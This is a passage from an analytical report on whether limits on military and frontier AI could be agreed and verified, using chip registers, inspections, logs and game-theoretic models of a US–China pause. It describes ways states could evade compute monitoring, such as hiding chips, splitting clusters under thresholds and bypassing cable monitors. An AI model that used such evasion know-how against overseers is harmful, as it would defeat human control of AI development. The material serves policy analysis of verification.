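This is weak evidence that an AI race would be safe. Most of the effect came from civil wars, and the researchers found no significant effect for direct conflict between two states. They also measured spending, which can rise without a rival responding and might barely reflect the race in speed that Scharre worries about.

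### Is AI a harder case?

In a December 2025 working paper, Dasdan compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight conditions that affect whether states can agree on limits, and rates AI worst on all eight. But the paper covers AI at or above human level, which Dasdan assumes could endanger everyone, while most military AI is far more limited. The last column applies each condition to particular military uses.

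| Condition | Earlier weapons, according to Dasdan | AI, according to Dasdan | Where the AI finding holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | Limited for chemical and biological, high for nuclear | Extreme, both military and economic | Frontier AI; much less for software that could launch nuclear weapons |
| Civilian and military use | Partly separable | Inseparable | Frontier AI; less for finished weapons |
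| Verification | Visible facilities or materials | Invisible software | Nearly all uses, to different degrees |
| Reputation | Taboo, or mixed stigma and prestige | Prestige | Frontier AI; not weapons that choose human targets |
| Cost of entry | Moderate to very high | Low | Small drones; much less for frontier AI |
| Substitutes | Conventional weapons | None | Frontier AI; less for drones, which people can fly |
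| Time to act | Decades | Years | Frontier AI |
| Source of pressure | Military | Military and economic | Frontier AI and chips |

Three of the eight conditions overlap. Strategic value, civilian use and economic pressure all count against limiting AI because the same technology serves armies and companies. Counting that fact three times makes the comparison look more one-sided than it is. Dasdan calls this dual use the decisive barrier, arguing that a country would have to stop economic AI to stop military AI. That may be true of a limit on building powerful models, but governments can also limit particular uses. Lasers were already in shops and hospitals in 1995, when states banned one kind of laser weapon without restricting other lasers.

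Dasdan's account of the earlier weapons is also too favourable. It describes biological weapons as observable because they need facilities, yet the Soviet Union hid a very large programme for more than 15 years. Dasdan acknowledges elsewhere that poor verification has left the Biological Weapons Convention largely ineffective. Dasdan also counts 1925 to 1993 as time that states had to deal with chemical weapons, but states banned the use of gas in 1925, ten years after its first large-scale use, and then took until 1993 to agree a full ban with inspections.

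The finding on reputation fits companies that compete to build the best model, but the Israeli and American denials and the UN votes suggest that it does not fit weapons that select people as targets. The size of the Pentagon's request for AI computing suggests that few countries can afford to compete at the frontier, although cheaper training methods may let others follow. Cost does much less to limit small drones with hobbyist computers, because almost any army can buy them.

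In the war between Russia and Ukraine, both sides went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. Dasdan cites this as evidence that limits fail under pressure, but it doesn't show that, because no government had agreed to limit remotely piloted drones. Limits can also hold during a war. Germany and the Western Allies had large stocks of poison gas in the Second World War and did not use it on the battlefield against each other, though fear of retaliation probably mattered more than the 1925 ban.

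In *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism*, Pearson names two further differences between AI and nuclear weapons, that armies already use AI in combat and that its development is far more opaque. Its current use makes AI harder to ban than blinding lasers, because commanders would lose something they rely on. This is true of targeting software and drones, but no state is known to let software decide on a nuclear launch. Banning that would resemble the laser ban, because states would give up something they do not yet depend on.

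Of these difficulties, opacity comes closest to affecting every military use. Even Dasdan accepts that chips are easier to detect than software and that drones are physically observable. But counting drones does not reveal which of them choose their own targets. Inspecting their code could, but it would also expose weaknesses to an enemy. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman see this conflict as a reason arms control is rare. In Zaporizhzhia, Ukrainian specialists worked out what the Russian drone's software had done only after they had its wreckage.

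## Could limits on military AI be verified?

Verification means checking that other parties keep an agreement. A government could try to check three things about a rival's military AI: how each weapon behaves and whether a human controls it, which systems the rival has fielded, and who trains frontier AI and with how much compute (chips, data centres and electricity). Each would require very different methods. An inspector can count the chips in a data centre, but cannot tell by looking at a drone whether it will wait for its pilot's permission to attack.

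*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), by a large group led from the University of Oxford, rates how well states could verify several kinds of agreement. Some of its ratings are below.

| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Rules on computing in data centres | No | Yes |
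| Detecting and responding to emergencies in AI computing | No | Maybe |
| Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The ratings are expert judgments, since nobody has built and tested such a system. But Harack and colleagues deliberately assumed a hard case, in which developers could spread training across many small data centres and the rules would have to cover secret work by armies and intelligence agencies.

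States do not always insist on verification. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a research centre at Uppsala University, examined 128 arms control treaties signed between 1817 and 2021 and found that 40% of the weapons they regulate have no oversight. Harack and colleagues argue that whether states demand verification depends partly on how much harm a secret breach could do. The great powers accepted a ban on biological weapons without inspectors, partly because they did not expect hidden violations to threaten them seriously, but they would not fully ban chemical weapons until they had a way to check compliance. Governments that expect major advantages from military AI are therefore unlikely to accept limits they cannot verify.

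### Why a weapon's behaviour is hardest to check

Suppose a treaty requires a person to confirm every target. Inspectors examine a drone and find software that waits for confirmation. A week later the army installs an update that removes this step, on that drone and on thousands of others. The airframe, camera and computer are the same as before. Harack and colleagues call this the software update problem.

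Arms inspectors have usually relied on physical differences. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned one Soviet missile, the SS-20, but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from their warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* contrasts this with AI. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside neural networks, but their methods do not yet provide evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

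Harack and colleagues considered several ways around the update problem. In one, a state could open up a weapon and show that its AI has no connection to the trigger. Inspectors would have to repeat this for every weapon of that type, and would learn a lot about its design. The state could also rewire the weapon later, or have a distant computer send the order to fire. The rule would still have some effect, because a weapon that needs a signal from elsewhere is much less useful when an enemy jams the radio.

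Another option is to cap the computing power on board a weapon and verify that its computer is too weak to let it act alone. The cap would have to be very low, because the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia chose its target with a small computer made for robots. A cap that low might also rule out the software that keeps a drone on a target its pilot has already chosen, which many armies would refuse to give up.

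Inspectors could instead approve one AI model and check that each weapon carries it. The weapon would display a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model, which would change if the model changed. This would require hardware that both sides trust, which does not yet exist, and probably physical access to the weapon. A stricter version would permanently lock the model into the device so that no one could update it after inspection, but armies at war, such as Ukraine's, depend on updates.

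The remaining approach is to check afterward what weapons did. Each weapon would keep a log, and the army would immediately hand over a cryptographic commitment, a code that fits only that log but doesn't reveal its contents to an enemy during the war. Years later, neutral analysts could read the log and use the code to check that the army had not altered it. However, the army could have recorded false data from the start, and a weapon that operates for months might produce more data than it can store.

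Inspectors could not tell from logs whether a human was really in control. Logs can show that an officer pressed a button 20 seconds after a target appeared on the screen, but not whether the officer looked at the evidence. If a treaty required "human judgment", inspectors would have to check something that happens partly in a person's head. They could more easily check a minimum review time or a requirement that two people approve.

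### Counting what armies have fielded

Satellites could help count uncrewed warships or large uncrewed aircraft, as they once helped count missile launchers. Limits on small drones would be harder to verify. When an army uses more than 10,000 a day, any count is out of date within a day, and factories can make military and civilian models on the same lines.

Software such as Maven or Lavender is even harder to count, because an army can copy a targeting program onto any suitable computer and satellites cannot see it. Harack and colleagues think a robust agreement on developing cyber weapons is infeasible for the same reason, since states can build and stockpile them in secret. They add that victims often cannot tell who attacked them, so even using such a weapon may not expose a violation.

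Counting can still be useful if it covers the right systems. An agreement might limit the number of large autonomous ships near a disputed coast, where each side's navy could count the other's ships. The limit wouldn't cover most military AI, but it would cover some of the ships most likely to start an accidental clash.

### When inspection helps an attacker

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states avoid arms control because inspectors would also gather information that rivals could use against them. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also show how to attack the base. Countries often explain the lack of arms control by saying that rivals would cheat, but the paper argues that this cannot be the whole explanation, because a state can always prove its honesty by letting inspectors in.

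Monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. Suppose inspectors need to visit at least four bases to have a good chance of catching a violation. If an attack would look worthwhile only after seven visits, four to six visits would satisfy both sides, but if it would look worthwhile after three, no number of visits would.

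In Coe and Vaynman's model, states can always reach a deal if inspection gives away no military advantage, however tempting it is to cheat. The result depends on the simplifying assumptions that monitors can miss a violation but never accuse an honest state, and that a state that opens itself up completely is certain to be caught if it cheats.

Iraq is their starkest case. Its government had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 and had no such weapons when the US invaded in 2003. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared that the US would use what inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. American intelligence agencies had almost no direct evidence that the programmes continued, but they presumed so because Iraq had hidden such work before.

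Coe and Vaynman found the same conflict in the years between the world wars. France wanted inspections to be sure that Germany stayed weaker, while Britain resisted them for fear of exposing its own military weaknesses. Governments did limit battleships, which spies could count without inspections. During the Cold War, most agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own. Coe and Vaynman chose these cases partly for their variety, so the cases show that the problem is widespread but not how often it was decisive.

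The conflict between inspection and military secrecy is likely to be worst when a weapon is small, quick to produce, spread over many sites and similar to civilian products, and when a state keeps other secrets in the same place. Targeting software has nearly all of these features. To check whether officers really review its proposals, an inspector would need to see the proposals, the intelligence behind them and the time spent on each. That information would show an enemy whom the army is watching, which sources it relies on and what its software looks for. The enemy could then hide its forces better or feed the software false signs.

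Cheating could also be fast, because one update could change the behaviour of a whole fleet of drones. Inspectors would need to look often as well as closely, which makes it harder to meet both of Coe and Vaynman's requirements at once.

Large data centres are easier to inspect than drones because there are far fewer of them, they are hard to hide, and many belong to companies that also serve civilian customers. The main secrets inside are the models, which are worth a great deal of money, and what customers do with them. Governments can reduce the risk that inspectors see other secrets by keeping AI chips away from military bases, as Harack and colleagues advise.

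Data centres still raise a security problem if a state thinks AI is central to its military strength, because an enemy could use a list of its chips' locations to choose targets. Harack and colleagues suggest that armies might use data centres built in shipping containers, which inspectors would check and fit with monitors before the army moved them to secret locations. This is meant to protect the sites, but nobody has shown that it would work.

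Rivals sometimes accept intrusive checks. In a later book, Vaynman links such agreements to political uncertainty, for example when a country changes its leaders. States that had expected deception then take a calculated risk on a deal with intensive verification. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could check AI without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets. The prospects are best for checking computing in data centres.

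### A draft agreement with numbers

Developers need data, algorithms and chips to train AI. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide, but advanced chips are expensive physical objects that come from a few manufacturers. Most proposals for verifying limits on frontier AI therefore start with chips.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is a draft treaty that shows what verification would involve. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organisation that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. The US and China would lead the agreement. It measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs, and clusters of chips against Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

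| What the draft covers | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a model with up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approved methods only, and written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of existing models with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s | Only in declared and monitored facilities |

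Sixteen H100s running at full speed perform 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴, so training a banned model on a cluster small enough to escape monitoring would be very slow. Sixteen of the chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limits would affect few individuals.

Scher and colleagues set the ban below the level of leading models at the time. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and 50 to 100 existing models had already passed 10²⁴. They would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limited computing instead. They call the numbers their best guesses and accept that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt such a treaty.

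The draft would do little about AI on the battlefield. A model that recognises vehicles or fuel tanks and runs on a drone's small computer would probably need far less training than the amount that triggers monitoring. Armies could also keep using the models they already have. The draft would limit competition in frontier AI, and would affect weapons mainly by limiting the general-purpose models that future military systems might use.

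### How inspectors would check training

The natural first step is for states to declare their chips. Under the draft, each state would have 120 days to find its large chip clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips' type, number, location and, where possible, serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified that they had been destroyed.

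Counting chips can expose a false declaration. If manufacturers' records show that a country received a million chips and inspectors find 990,000, the country can be hiding at most 10,000, unless it also makes chips in secret. But 10,000 H100s, 1% of the total, could in principle perform 10²⁴ operations in a little over a day, and about 400 could do it in a month. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

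Smuggling matters because a government could easily afford 400 chips, which cost around $12 million at 2025 prices. It could split them into 25 clusters of 16, each small enough to stay outside the declared facilities. Linking the clusters for one training run would break the rules, but inspectors would have to discover the link. In practice, the government would need more than 400 chips, because chips rarely run at full speed and training across separate sites is less efficient. Harack and colleagues nevertheless advise planning for a future in which that loss of efficiency is small.

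Inspectors in a data centre can confirm that the declared chips are there, that nobody has moved them and that the ones a state says are off are off, but they cannot see what a running chip is calculating. Even with detailed data on how hard the chips are working, they cannot reliably tell training a new model from answering customers' questions. The draft therefore gives inspectors access to the training code and data, and lets them halt a run that shows worrying results. They may not take storage devices out of the building, which limits what they could steal.

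They would also need to visit undeclared sites. The draft allows these challenge inspections only if its governing council approves them by consensus, and the council's first members would be the US and China. Either could apparently block an inspection of its own territory, much as the Soviet Union could have blocked a Security Council inquiry into its biological weapons.

Hardware could monitor the chips when no inspector is present. Some leading AI chips already have security features that can prove which program was run without revealing the data. Adding new features would take years, and a rival might suspect that they contain a back door. Engineers cannot fully check a finished advanced chip for one without destroying it.

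Harack and colleagues see more promise in separate devices attached to the network cables between chips. These can use older, simpler components that both sides could build or inspect together, perhaps within months of focused work. The process would run as follows:

1. As data passes through the cables, the device calculates a code for it, which commits the state to that data.
2. The state later sends the full data, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard.
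3. Computers there check that the data matches the code and test whether the training kept to the rules.
4. Each side learns the result of the test, but not the data.

This would ease the conflict between transparency and security, because the inspecting state would see a verdict without seeing the model. It would fail if someone found a way into the neutral data centre or ran extra cables that bypassed the device. It would also miss any chips the inspected state had not declared. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that the cost and difficulty of doing this at scale are unknown.

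Intelligence agencies would look for those undeclared chips. Satellites can spot large new buildings and power lines, and spies and hackers can find out who is buying equipment. Agencies need no permission to do this, and a state that expects them to find its hidden sites has less reason to lie in its declaration. But they might miss a few hundred chips in an ordinary office building. An agency that finds something may hesitate to publish the evidence, because it could reveal the source. Harack and colleagues conclude that intelligence alone cannot reliably verify rules on training.

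Insiders can reveal secret work that satellites miss. In Iraq, inspectors learned of most of the hidden biological weapons programme only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier AI research, so a secret project would have to recruit from a fairly small group. Their draft would protect and reward whistleblowers and have inspectors interview researchers.

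A state can set up such a programme quickly, but it cannot count on anyone coming forward. Researchers may not know what their work is for, and a government can silence them by threatening their families. Harack and colleagues would use it only alongside other methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) likewise proposes six layers of verification for large-scale AI, and concludes that research must make significant progress before states could rely on them.

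### How good does detection have to be?

No verification method would catch every violation, but an agreement does not need perfect detection. In the payoff example from the race models, a state gets 3 for keeping an agreement, 4 for cheating on it and 1 if both sides race.

Suppose inspectors catch a cheating state with probability *p*, and the state then pays a fine *F*, measured in the same units. Cheating is worth 4 − *pF* on average, so a state gains nothing by cheating if *pF* is at least 1. With a fine of 2.5, inspectors need to catch cheating 40% of the time. With a fine of 5, they need to catch it only 20% of the time.

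If inspectors also wrongly accuse an honest state 10% of the time, a fine of 2.5 lowers the value of keeping the agreement from 3 to 2.75, so they must catch cheating 50% of the time instead of 40% to deter it.

A great power is unlikely to accept a fine, so the likelier penalty for cheating is that the agreement ends and both sides race, as in the repeated version of the payoff example. Suppose the rival discovers the cheating only after *k* periods, and let δ be the discount factor, the value a state puts on the next period's payoff relative to this one's. Cheating then has an average discounted payoff of 4(1 − δᵏ) + δᵏ, compared with 3 for keeping the agreement. Neither side gains by cheating when δᵏ is at least 1/3.

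| Discount factor | Longest delay before discovery that still deters |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 periods |
| 0.9 | 10 periods |
| 0.95 | 21 periods |

A period could be a month or a year, but a government with a discount factor of 0.9 per month is far more impatient than one with a discount factor of 0.9 per year.

In practice, the date of discovery would be uncertain. If inspectors have the same chance of discovering a violation in every period, a chance of about 5.6% is enough to deter a state with a discount factor of 0.9. But a state that cheated anyway would have a 56% chance of going undiscovered for ten periods. Weak monitoring can therefore deter a rational government while giving other states little protection if a government miscalculates and cheats.

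Gan finds the same gap in a model of a pause between the US and China. In the main example, a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to make cheating unprofitable, but a secret advance would still have a 68% chance of succeeding. Cutting that chance to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times the most that either country would accept in the example. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, so the military secrets it reveals would be an additional burden.

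This arithmetic assumes that a state can still respond after it discovers the cheating. A breakout is a secret move beyond the agreed limits, and the response window is the time other states have to answer it before it becomes decisive. In one of Gan's examples, the country that cheats catches up with the leader in 8.6 months, so discovering the breakout after ten months is too late. Limits on frontier AI would need fast detection if a lead could be decisive, but limits on drones could work with slower checks because a rival can copy or counter a new drone after it appears. Logs are therefore more useful for drones than they would be for frontier AI, even if nobody reads them until after a war.

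### What the lack of an agreement does to verification

No state has to give its rivals a list of its AI chips or autonomous weapons. The parties to the 1922 naval treaty began by exchanging inventories of their battleships, and the US and the Soviet Union exchanged data on the locations of their nuclear forces under START I. Without such a baseline, each side in negotiations on AI would have to estimate the other's chips from sales records, satellite images and intelligence, and would probably suspect that the other's first declaration was incomplete.

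Some of this work could be done by each government alone, without a treaty. Harack and colleagues recommend that governments start tracking AI chips and the machines that make them. National records would help a government know what its own companies own, but a rival would still want to check them.

Smuggling widens the gap in the count. American export controls give the seller's government a reason to trace chips, but a buyer that has evaded the controls has a strong reason to keep its chips secret. An agreement like the draft would require the receiving state to declare the chips as well, so that inspectors could compare both states' records. A government determined to cheat would still hide some. But at present even a government with nothing else to hide has no duty to report smuggled chips, and it could lose its supplier by admitting to them. A register would work better for large AI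 chips than for the hobbyist computers found in Russian drones, because the chips are far fewer and more expensive.

There is also no inspectorate for military AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, and the US and Russia carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years of START I. For AI, states would have to recruit inspectors, agree on their access and build equipment that both sides trust. Harack and colleagues estimate that this work would need to start at least a year, and perhaps a few years, before full verification could begin. A treaty signed in a hurry after an accident would therefore rely at first on intelligence agencies and trust. Rivals could develop and test the equipment together before agreeing to any limits, but they have little reason to pay for it while no limits are expected.

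Inspectors would also need to know what counts as a violation. The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026) attributes the deadlock over defining autonomous weapons to governments' fear of restricting their own forces. The 2025 draft agreement on superintelligence avoids some of this difficulty by setting a numerical threshold for computing clusters, equal to the power of 16 H100s. Nobody has found an equally simple measure for human control.

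A treaty from the Geneva talks could supply a definition, but it would not bring inspectors or solve the software update problem. A definition would still help when the other side recovers a weapon. If Russia had accepted an agreed rule on who must choose the target, the specialists who read the Zaporizhzhia drone's code could have shown that Russia had broken it.

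## Does waiting make an agreement harder?

A government that distrusts today's inspection tools, or thinks its rivals are not yet worried enough, could delay limits on AI until conditions improve. Waiting would do little harm if they do improve, but it could do a lot if, in the meantime, chips become easier to hide, powerful models spread, and armies come to depend on the systems an agreement would have limited.

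### How delay could close options

Better algorithms would weaken any limit on frontier AI that relies on counting chips. Scher and colleagues believe that their draft treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that new development methods could make it less effective.

If the computing needed to train a model of a given ability halves every year, a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations, the most the draft allows, would take about 3 × 10²² in five years. Sixteen H100 chips, the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored, could then train it in about three weeks instead of two years. Governments could lower the thresholds, but they would then have to monitor many more ordinary users.

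Models also spread once they exist. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, cannot recall the copies. Competitors can imitate an unpublished model by training their own on its answers, a technique called distillation. In April 2026 the White House accused Chinese actors of doing this to American models on an industrial scale, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The White House did not accuse the Chinese government of endorsing the practice.

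Armies build plans, training and careers around the tools they have. Garcia argues that time to govern military AI is running out because this "institutional entrenchment" makes adoption hard to reverse. A rule that slowed planning with Maven, for example, would now deprive American forces of a method they rely on. But governments have given up entrenched weapons before, including battleships and landmines. Delay also hinders some limits more than others. Governments would still give up little if they banned software from launching nuclear weapons.

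Rivals may also catch up, although the evidence is mixed. Ferguson thinks Chinese AI is approaching parity with American AI. Exame's *China teria solicitado uso de modelo mais avançado da Anthropic* (2026), citing The New York Times, reported in May that assessments inside the US government and industry suggested the American lead might have grown from about six months to between nine months and a year. A former State Department official told the Los Angeles Times that leaders of Chinese laboratories have complained of a shortage of computing power. But Chinese companies have narrowed the gap before, and DeepSeek has adapted its newest model to chips made by Huawei, a Chinese company.

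### Plan A

The AI Futures Project published the most detailed proposal for a long pause, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. In its scenario, Plan A, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that delay "gives society more time to prepare".

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, explains the steps:

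1. The US and China agree to regulate AI jointly and take control of the supply of new chips, which only a few companies can design or make.
2. They trace existing chips through customer records and the size of data centres. The project estimates that they could find 98.5%.
3. They move the chips into data centres that each side can audit. The monitoring equipment would take one to two years to prepare.
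4. From the early 2030s, both countries raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities at the same rate.
5. In 2035 they pause at the level of top human experts and use those systems to work on making more powerful AI safe. They restart in 2040.

The pause cannot last indefinitely. Agreements collapse, as New START did. A country that hid 1.5% of its chips might build an AI that gives it a decisive military advantage, although the project estimates that this would take more than a decade. And if chips and algorithms improve until a university's computers can train a dangerous model, inspectors will no longer be able to find every site.

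Plan A assumes that American leaders make only good decisions and that other governments pursue their own interests. It expects China to accept an agreement partly because China is behind and an enforced tie would improve its position. A delay that let China catch up would weaken that incentive. The leading country has less to gain from a tie. In May, the policy analyst Aalok Mehta told the Los Angeles Times that American policymakers showed almost no support for formal talks with China on AI governance because they saw a race that only one side could win.

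### Why time runs out during a pause

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tested whether an agreement like Plan A could last. Gan's November 2026 model has a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up ideas and methods from the leader. This diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month and accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at the start.

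In a simplified calculation, a follower six months behind needs about 12 months to catch up if the leader stops, because it has less to copy as the gap shrinks. If the gap is 100 points, a follower keeping pace with the leader gains about 16.7 points a month, roughly 13.3 from diffusion and 3.3 from its own research. Once the leader stops and the gap has shrunk to 50, diffusion adds only 6.7 points a month. Near the end, the follower relies almost entirely on its own research. In general, catching up takes ln(1 + *u*)/δ months, where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and *u* is the initial ratio of diffusion to own research. Here δ is 0.133 and *u* is 4, which gives about 12 months.

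Now suppose both countries keep to a pause, so the gap stays at 100, but their computing power continues to grow. Gan assumes that it doubles every six months and that quadrupling it makes research twice as fast. After 24 months, the follower could do its own research four times as fast as at the start, gaining about 13.3 points a month. If it began cheating then, it would catch up in about 5 months under the simplified formula. Gan's full calculation, which also lets research speed up while the follower is catching up, gives 5.74 months.

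The catch-up time is how long the leader has to respond. It shrinks by more than half even though neither country has broken the agreement and the gap between their best models has not changed.

### What the two countries would pay for monitoring

Inspectors could make up for a shorter window by monitoring more closely, but that takes more money and effort, and Gan asks when it takes too much. In the main example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 0.6 if it waits while its rival advances. A country caught cheating in time gets 1.0, because the other side restarts and both race.

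To deter cheating, inspectors must keep the chance of catching it in time at 32%, so the cost of monitoring rises in inverse proportion as the time available to catch it shrinks. Pausing together is worth 1.5 more to each country than racing, so neither will spend more than that on monitoring.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Cost of monitoring, per country | Value of the pause after that cost |
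|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 0.70 |

At month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but the pause would be worth less than the 1.0 from racing, so both governments would refuse it. The two limits meet when the window is 6.89 months long. The follower's catch-up time falls to that level at month 18.9, the last point at which the two countries would cooperate voluntarily. Changing one assumption at a time moves this date considerably.

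| Assumption | Last month of cooperation |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cooperation never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader expects 55% of the control in a race, not half | 10.8 |
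| Equal countries, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| Equal countries, and a six-month lead is decisive | Cooperation never starts |

The model's range ends at month 31.8, because after that Gan's 36-month pause would end before a cheating follower could catch up.

Matched safety research helps by making the pause safer. In Gan's simulations, it cuts the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by about a third. In the game, this reduction raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6, which makes cheating less tempting and the burden of monitoring easier to accept. A window of 5.44 months is then long enough.

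A narrowing gap makes an agreement harder in one respect, because rivals that are more alike have less time. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader, and relies entirely on its own research, catches up in 4.4 months. That is below the critical 6.89 months even on the first day, so the pause could not begin unless monitoring became cheaper. If monitoring cost half as much, a window of 3.45 months would be enough. At the original cost, such a follower would have to be at least 11.6 months behind for cooperation to start.

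None of these dates comes near Plan A's five years. Plan A is also harder than Gan's main example in one way, because a shared capability ceiling would bring the two countries close to equality before the pause. It is easier in another, because a cheating country could use only the few chips it had hidden, while Gan's cheater runs a research programme that grows with all its chips. This may be one reason why the AI Futures Project expects a secret programme to need more than a decade. The project also asks when a cheater would gain a decisive advantage, while in Gan's main example a follower succeeds as soon as it passes the paused leader.

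### Domestic limits while a rival races

Without an agreement, a government might limit its own companies, but some domestic limits backfire in Gan's simulations. One rule caps the monthly risk of catastrophe and slows development whenever the risk would exceed the cap. If the leading country had no rival, this rule would lower its risk of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65%. With a rival racing at full speed, it raises the global risk from 80% to 97%. Another rule makes companies use AI models that are several months old for their research. It would lower the leading country's risk to 68% without a rival, but it raises the global risk to 87% with one.

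The two rules slow the leader late in the process, when AI is most capable and most dangerous. The follower then draws close, so two dangerous programmes run at once. Other domestic limits do lower the global risk, even with the rival racing:

- Moving computing power from customers to safety research, so that safety gets a quarter of the total, lowers it to 57%.
- Giving safety research a quarter of all computing power and research on stronger models 5% throughout lowers it to 41%.
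- Pausing alone for 12 months while continuing safety research lowers it to 29%.

A 12-month pause by both countries lowers the risk only slightly more, to 27%. An agreement helps more by letting a pause last longer. A leader pausing alone must restart after 12 months or let the follower overtake. If both countries pause for 24 months, the risk falls to 7%.

All these percentages assume that the first country to finish its programme removes the danger from the other's, for example by building defences against it. If both programmes continue to the end, the risk is 79% after a joint 24-month pause and 94% after the 12-month pause by the leader alone. Whether an agreement would make the world much safer therefore depends heavily on what happens after the pause.

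### How far to trust the dates

The dates are more precise than the inputs justify. Gan took the six-month lag, the 12-month catch-up time and the 75% risk from the AI Futures Project, which set out its ideas for domestic rules in *How to pace the US frontier*. These figures are judgments for a worked example. Gan also chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring, and writes that no evidence guides the values for survival and control. The finding that the window shrinks is more reliable than any particular date, because it holds for every positive rate of growth in research capacity.

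Gan's model leaves out the military secrets that inspectors might learn, so governments might refuse monitoring well before its cost reached Gan's limit. The model also assumes that inspectors never accuse an honest country, and false accusations would make cooperation harder still. But it leaves out repeated renewals of the agreement too, which could make cooperation easier by giving each country more to lose.

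In the main example, a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause overtakes the leader, which has stopped development. But if the leader restarts on schedule, it still reaches the most advanced level first, in month 39.6, because it has far more computing power. The breakout is decisive only if the follower can use its brief lead, perhaps to disable the leader's networks. Governments that doubted the value of such a brief lead would have less reason to cheat or to fear cheating.

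### The years before a pause

Gan's model measures the window from the start of a pause. The window then shrinks because the number of chips grows while the leader's AI models stay the same. In a full-speed race, the leader's models keep improving too, and the follower's catch-up time falls only from 12 months to 9.9. Gan's model therefore does not show that each year without an agreement uses up a year of a fixed window.

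The relative positions of the US and China at signing still matter. If China gained computing power faster than the US before then, it would rely less on copying, and the window would be shorter from the first day of the agreement. If the American lead has grown to nine months or more, the window may have lengthened since the 2024 talks.

Signing early can fail in one version of the model, where Gan replaces the assumed payoffs with the risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario. Racing is then so dangerous that a leader who discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than restart. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it. The threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation then lasts until month 10.4. More safety research before a pause might make cooperation possible sooner, which is a reason to do that research while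 waiting.

### Better tools and sudden alarm

Part of the case for waiting is that an agreement may become easier to verify. Harack and colleagues expect research and policy in the next few years to lower the cost of checking an agreement and ease security worries. In Gan's model, halving the cost of monitoring adds nearly 13 months to cooperation, more than any other change in the table. But the tools will improve only if somebody pays for them. If years passed without that work, inspectors would have more chips to find and no better tools for finding them.

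Alarm could also change what governments are willing to accept. In the 2024 talks in Geneva, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times. The Trump administration later showed little interest in continuing the talks. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because of its hacking ability. Officials told the newspaper that shared alarm over Mythos had prompted quiet discussions of reviving an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, said the administration's attitude had "all changed in the past few weeks".

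Both governments had reason to fear cyberattacks that used AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) wrote before the summit that frontier models had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and that Chinese models would probably soon pose comparable risks. Laurie Chen of Reuters reported that China's exclusion from early access to Mythos had raised concerns that attackers could use the model against Chinese software and banks.

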